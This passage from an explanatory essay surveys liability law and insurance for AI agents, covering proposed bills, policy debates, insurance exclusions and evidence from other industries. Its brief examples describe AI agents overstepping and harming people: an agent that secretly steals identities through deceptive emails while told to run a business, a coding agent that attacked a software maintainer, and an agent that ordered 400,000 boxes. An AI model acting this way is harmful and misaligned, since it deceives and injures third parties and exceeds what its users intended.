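Weil helped to design a simpler proposal, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities through deceptive emails. Under the bill, victims could recover damages from the model's developer by proving that the agent's conduct would have been a civil wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the wrong depends on a particular state of mind, the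 court would presume that the agent had it if the same behaviour would suggest it in a person.

The developer could probably have prevented the thefts most easily in that case, since the user could not have detected them. But the victim has to prove that other people could not have foreseen the thefts, which may be difficult. If a careless user with no money could have foreseen them, the bill's special rule would not apply, and the victim would need an ordinary claim against the developer.

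### A model bill and the CLAIM Act

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that treats developing the most powerful AI models like blasting with explosives. If such a model caused a catastrophe, its developer would be strictly liable, and victims would not have to prove a defect. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months.

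Under the bill, only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be liable. It exempts businesses that use the models, ordinary users and universities, and it voids any contract that requires someone else to reimburse the developer. A developer that releases a model openly would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes from any version of it for five years. LawAI has also urged US senators to consider limits on powerful developers' use of such contracts to avoid responsibility.

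One weakness of the bill is that it applies only to disasters so large that the developer may be unable to pay for them. The Institute's summary does not mention compulsory insurance or damages for near misses. The bill's strict liability would probably influence the richest companies, which have the most to lose, but a smaller developer might behave much like the company with $100 million. The bill would not help the box-maker. A separate model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model and let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable.

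Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft has no such focus on catastrophes. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc notes, so a victim would not have to identify a missing precaution. This resembles Herbosch's rule for outsiders, at least as it applies to developers. Discussion drafts are released for comment, and much could change before Trahan introduces a bill.

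### The case against relying on lawsuits

Three specialists in AI governance, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, think that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, should supplement regulation. Weil, who disagrees, reports that they would use it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate properly. They argue that tort law is poorly suited to very large harms and changes too slowly to keep up with the technology, and that some companies may ignore the threat of a lawsuit because they underestimate the danger. They also worry that strict liability would hinder innovation.

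Weil replies that legislators can write liability rules without waiting for judges, and that compulsory insurance would make companies deal with insurers, who are more cautious. He thinks regulation would hinder innovation at least as much as liability would for the same reduction in risk, because agencies know less about AI than the companies do. Regulators may also require measures that achieve nothing and overlook others that would help.

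Each side seems right about different precautions. The need to monitor a hacking test is already well known, so a regulator can require monitoring today, without any victim having to prove anything. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable agent reliable, so a regulator can't ensure it with a rule, but the prospect of paying large damages might lead a company to look for a way.

Weil (2024) also admits that liability has limits. *The limits of liability* explains that near-miss damages cannot deter a kind of disaster that gives no warning, and that companies will underinvest in safety research because competitors can use the results without paying. If a developer moves abroad, a victim may be unable to collect a judgment. Liability also has little influence on governments, which are often immune and whose officials respond more to politics than to money. Finally, some chains of cause and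 effect are too long for a court to impose liability. If one company's published research let its rivals catch up, and the resulting race led another company to release a dangerous agent, no court would hold the first company liable.

Kevin Frazier, who works on AI and law at the University of Texas, is more worried about small developers and innovation. According to Weil, Frazier fears that dozens of different state laws would burden these developers and that judges lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. Weil answers that the basic principles of negligence are much the same everywhere, and that strict liability gives companies no list of requirements to meet, so nothing can vary from state to state. This goes too far, because states also differ in how they divide a loss between several parties, for example, and in how much they let juries award. A small developer may settle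 even a weak claim because a trial would cost more than the settlement.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in President Trump's White House in 2025, warns that judges and juries could make AI policy through individual lawsuits, with companies learning the rules only after they have acted. He has suggested that government-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then be protected from some claims over their customers' misuse. This would make the law more predictable, but victims would have one fewer party to sue, and the certifiers would need the independence that India's pollution auditors lacked.

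Ball would keep tort law, though. His draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), proposes to "clarify and reinforce the common law as a means of AI governance". It would also create a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary state rules. He therefore disagrees with Weil mostly about how far lawsuits should reach and how predictable they can be.

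### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration also wants to rely heavily on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if creators "are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. The president has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). In October, his new AI task force demanded prompt incident reports and threatened unspecified consequences for noncompliance.

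This is a change of emphasis from earlier in 2026, when, according to The Fulcrum, a federal policy framework recommended that developers not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability. An administration could hold a developer liable for its own carelessness but not for a customer's crime without contradicting itself, though many cases involve both.

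Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws on hacking and product liability may not be strong enough for agents. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, said it was unsettled whether companies have a legal duty to secure their models so they don't contribute to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. According to Roll Call, Senator Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party. His proposals include the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products, and the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers hacking.

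A July 2026 study cited by Douglas gives some support to the administration's confidence in judges. It covered 559 federal court opinions in which AI had played a part in the arguments, and found that courts had mostly applied existing doctrines instead of inventing new ones. However, existing doctrines often don't compensate a business for a purely financial loss. A policy that relied on lawsuits to keep agents safe would need to change that, or companies would have little reason to prevent such losses.

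### How insurance could reward care

Insurance can give a company a reason to take care even if the company couldn't pay for a disaster itself. Suppose the law required the company with $100 million to insure against the full $1 billion of harm. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $10 million without the $2 million precaution and $5 million with it. The company would take the precaution, because it would save $3 million overall.

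Partial cover would be enough in this example. A policy for the first $500 million would cost $5 million without the precaution and $2.5 million with it, and that $2.5 million saving justifies spending $2 million on the precaution. Weil suggests that compulsory insurance should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to release the model.

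This depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the company has taken the precaution. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would make matters worse, because a careless company would pass its losses to the insurer without paying more. Agents are difficult to assess because an agent's record may predict little after its supplier replaces the model, whereas a driver's record helps predict next year's accidents.

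### What insurers have stopped covering

Many American businesses have a *commercial general liability* policy, which pays if they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defamation. ISO, an organisation that drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One version excludes claims for injury, property damage and defamation, while a narrower one excludes only claims for defamation and similar wrongs. By September the exclusions were on thousands of policies, as Rosanes reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026).

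Under the broader exclusion, a landlord would probably have no cover if his AI agent switched off the heating and the pipes burst. The operator of the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer could lose cover under either version. The shop that ordered 400,000 boxes would be no worse off, because general liability policies do not usually cover purely financial losses. Professional liability policies often do, but Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, finds that AI exclusions are spreading to those too.

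Lyons (*Arising Out of AI?*, 2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover, and these could be difficult to resolve. If an agent draws up a maintenance schedule and a plumber following it floods a building, the insurer may say that the damage arose from AI, and the landlord that it arose from the plumbing. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

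Most insurance policies still do not mention AI. Insurers call this *silent AI*, and Douglas cites a report estimating that more than 90% of their exposure to AI risks is in such policies. This helps customers who can persuade a court that the ordinary wording covers their claim, but an insurer that has not priced a risk cannot reward anyone for reducing it.

An exclusion might make a large company more careful, since it would have to pay for its own mistakes. For a small shop, it may just mean that a victim wins in court but cannot collect the money.

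### What cover businesses can buy

Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has offered a policy since 2018 that pays when an AI system performs worse than its seller guaranteed. Armilla, which assesses AI systems, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for claims that arise when a tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits agents against its own safety standard and sells insurance based on the results. Lucas describes AI liability cover sold by Testudo.

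These audits could reward care directly, because an agent without a spending limit might fail the audit or cost more to insure. But the market is young, and Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported in August that no *admitted* insurer (one licensed by the state) offered a product that could replace the cover removed by the new exclusions. A business that buys from a non-admitted insurer usually has no state guarantee fund to rely on if that insurer fails.

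### Why catastrophic losses are hard to insure

Insurers can predict their total losses when customers have accidents independently. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It should expect about 100 claims, costing $10 million, and will rarely receive more than 130. Now suppose that all the shops' agents run on one model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would owe nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. If it had saved only its premiums, it would probably go bankrupt.

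The second case is closer to the real market for agents, because almost all the products in the AI Agent Index ran on one of three model families. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base their prices on, and past experience might not be a reliable guide to new models anyway.

In 1957, the US Price-Anderson Act required nuclear power companies to buy insurance and limited their liability, so that the public would bear much of any loss above the limit. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggest that the act could be a model for AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do this for an arbitrarily capable AI system. He wants developers to remain liable for the worst outcomes so that they have a reason to avoid them.

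The choice partly depends on whether the aim is to compensate victims or to prevent the disaster. A public guarantee would pay victims more reliably than a bankrupt developer could. But a limit on liability would weaken the developer's incentive to take care, just as bankruptcy does, because the developer would ignore any loss above the limit. A government could charge developers for the guarantee according to their risk, but its officials would have to estimate a price that private insurers could not.

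### Evidence from other industries

No study has yet measured whether liability makes AI agents safer. Research on other industries suggests that liability and insurance can change behaviour, though not always as lawmakers intended.

The best evidence for risk-based premiums comes from insurance for underground fuel tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared an American state that stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund with states that kept their funds. Tank owners in the first state had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. They found in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. But an insurer would find it much harder to inspect an AI agent than to check a tank's age and construction.

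Texas made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy by requiring them to provide financial security. Judson Boomhower reported in 2019 that small producers' environmental records then improved substantially and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. This supports Weil's case for compulsory insurance, but also Frazier's fear that liability hurts small companies. Whether that harm is a bad result depends on how careful the companies that leave were.

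Small aircraft provide an unusually direct test of the cheapest-preventer idea. Since 1994, American manufacturers have generally been free of product liability once an aircraft is eighteen years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents became less likely when aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Pilots have a great deal of control over a flight, so the result supports Herbosch's view that people who choose a risky product should bear some responsibility for using it carefully. It gives little support for exempting developers from liability for what an AI agent does while its user is asleep and can't control it.

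Studies of car insurance give mixed evidence on whether liability makes drivers more careful. In 2004 Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose in American states that replaced some lawsuits between drivers with "no-fault" insurance, as one would expect if liability had encouraged care. They also found that having insurance made drivers less careful. Other researchers have found no clear effect from no-fault laws, so how much liability deters careless driving remains uncertain.

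Liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s several companies stopped making a childhood vaccine in the United States after a wave of lawsuits, some over injuries the vaccine probably had not caused. In 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose, and most victims must apply to it before they can sue. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) similarly treats relief for victims as separate from liability and insurance, and argues that policymakers should combine all three for AI agents. A levy on agents could pay small claims quickly, but a flat levy would not reward a designer for adding a spending limit.

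The arguments for Weil's punitive damages for near misses and for strict liability for AI catastrophes rest on theory, because neither has a comparable record. The research on tanks, wells, aircraft and cars covers accidents frequent enough for economists to count, so it can't show how a company would respond to a one-in-500 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.
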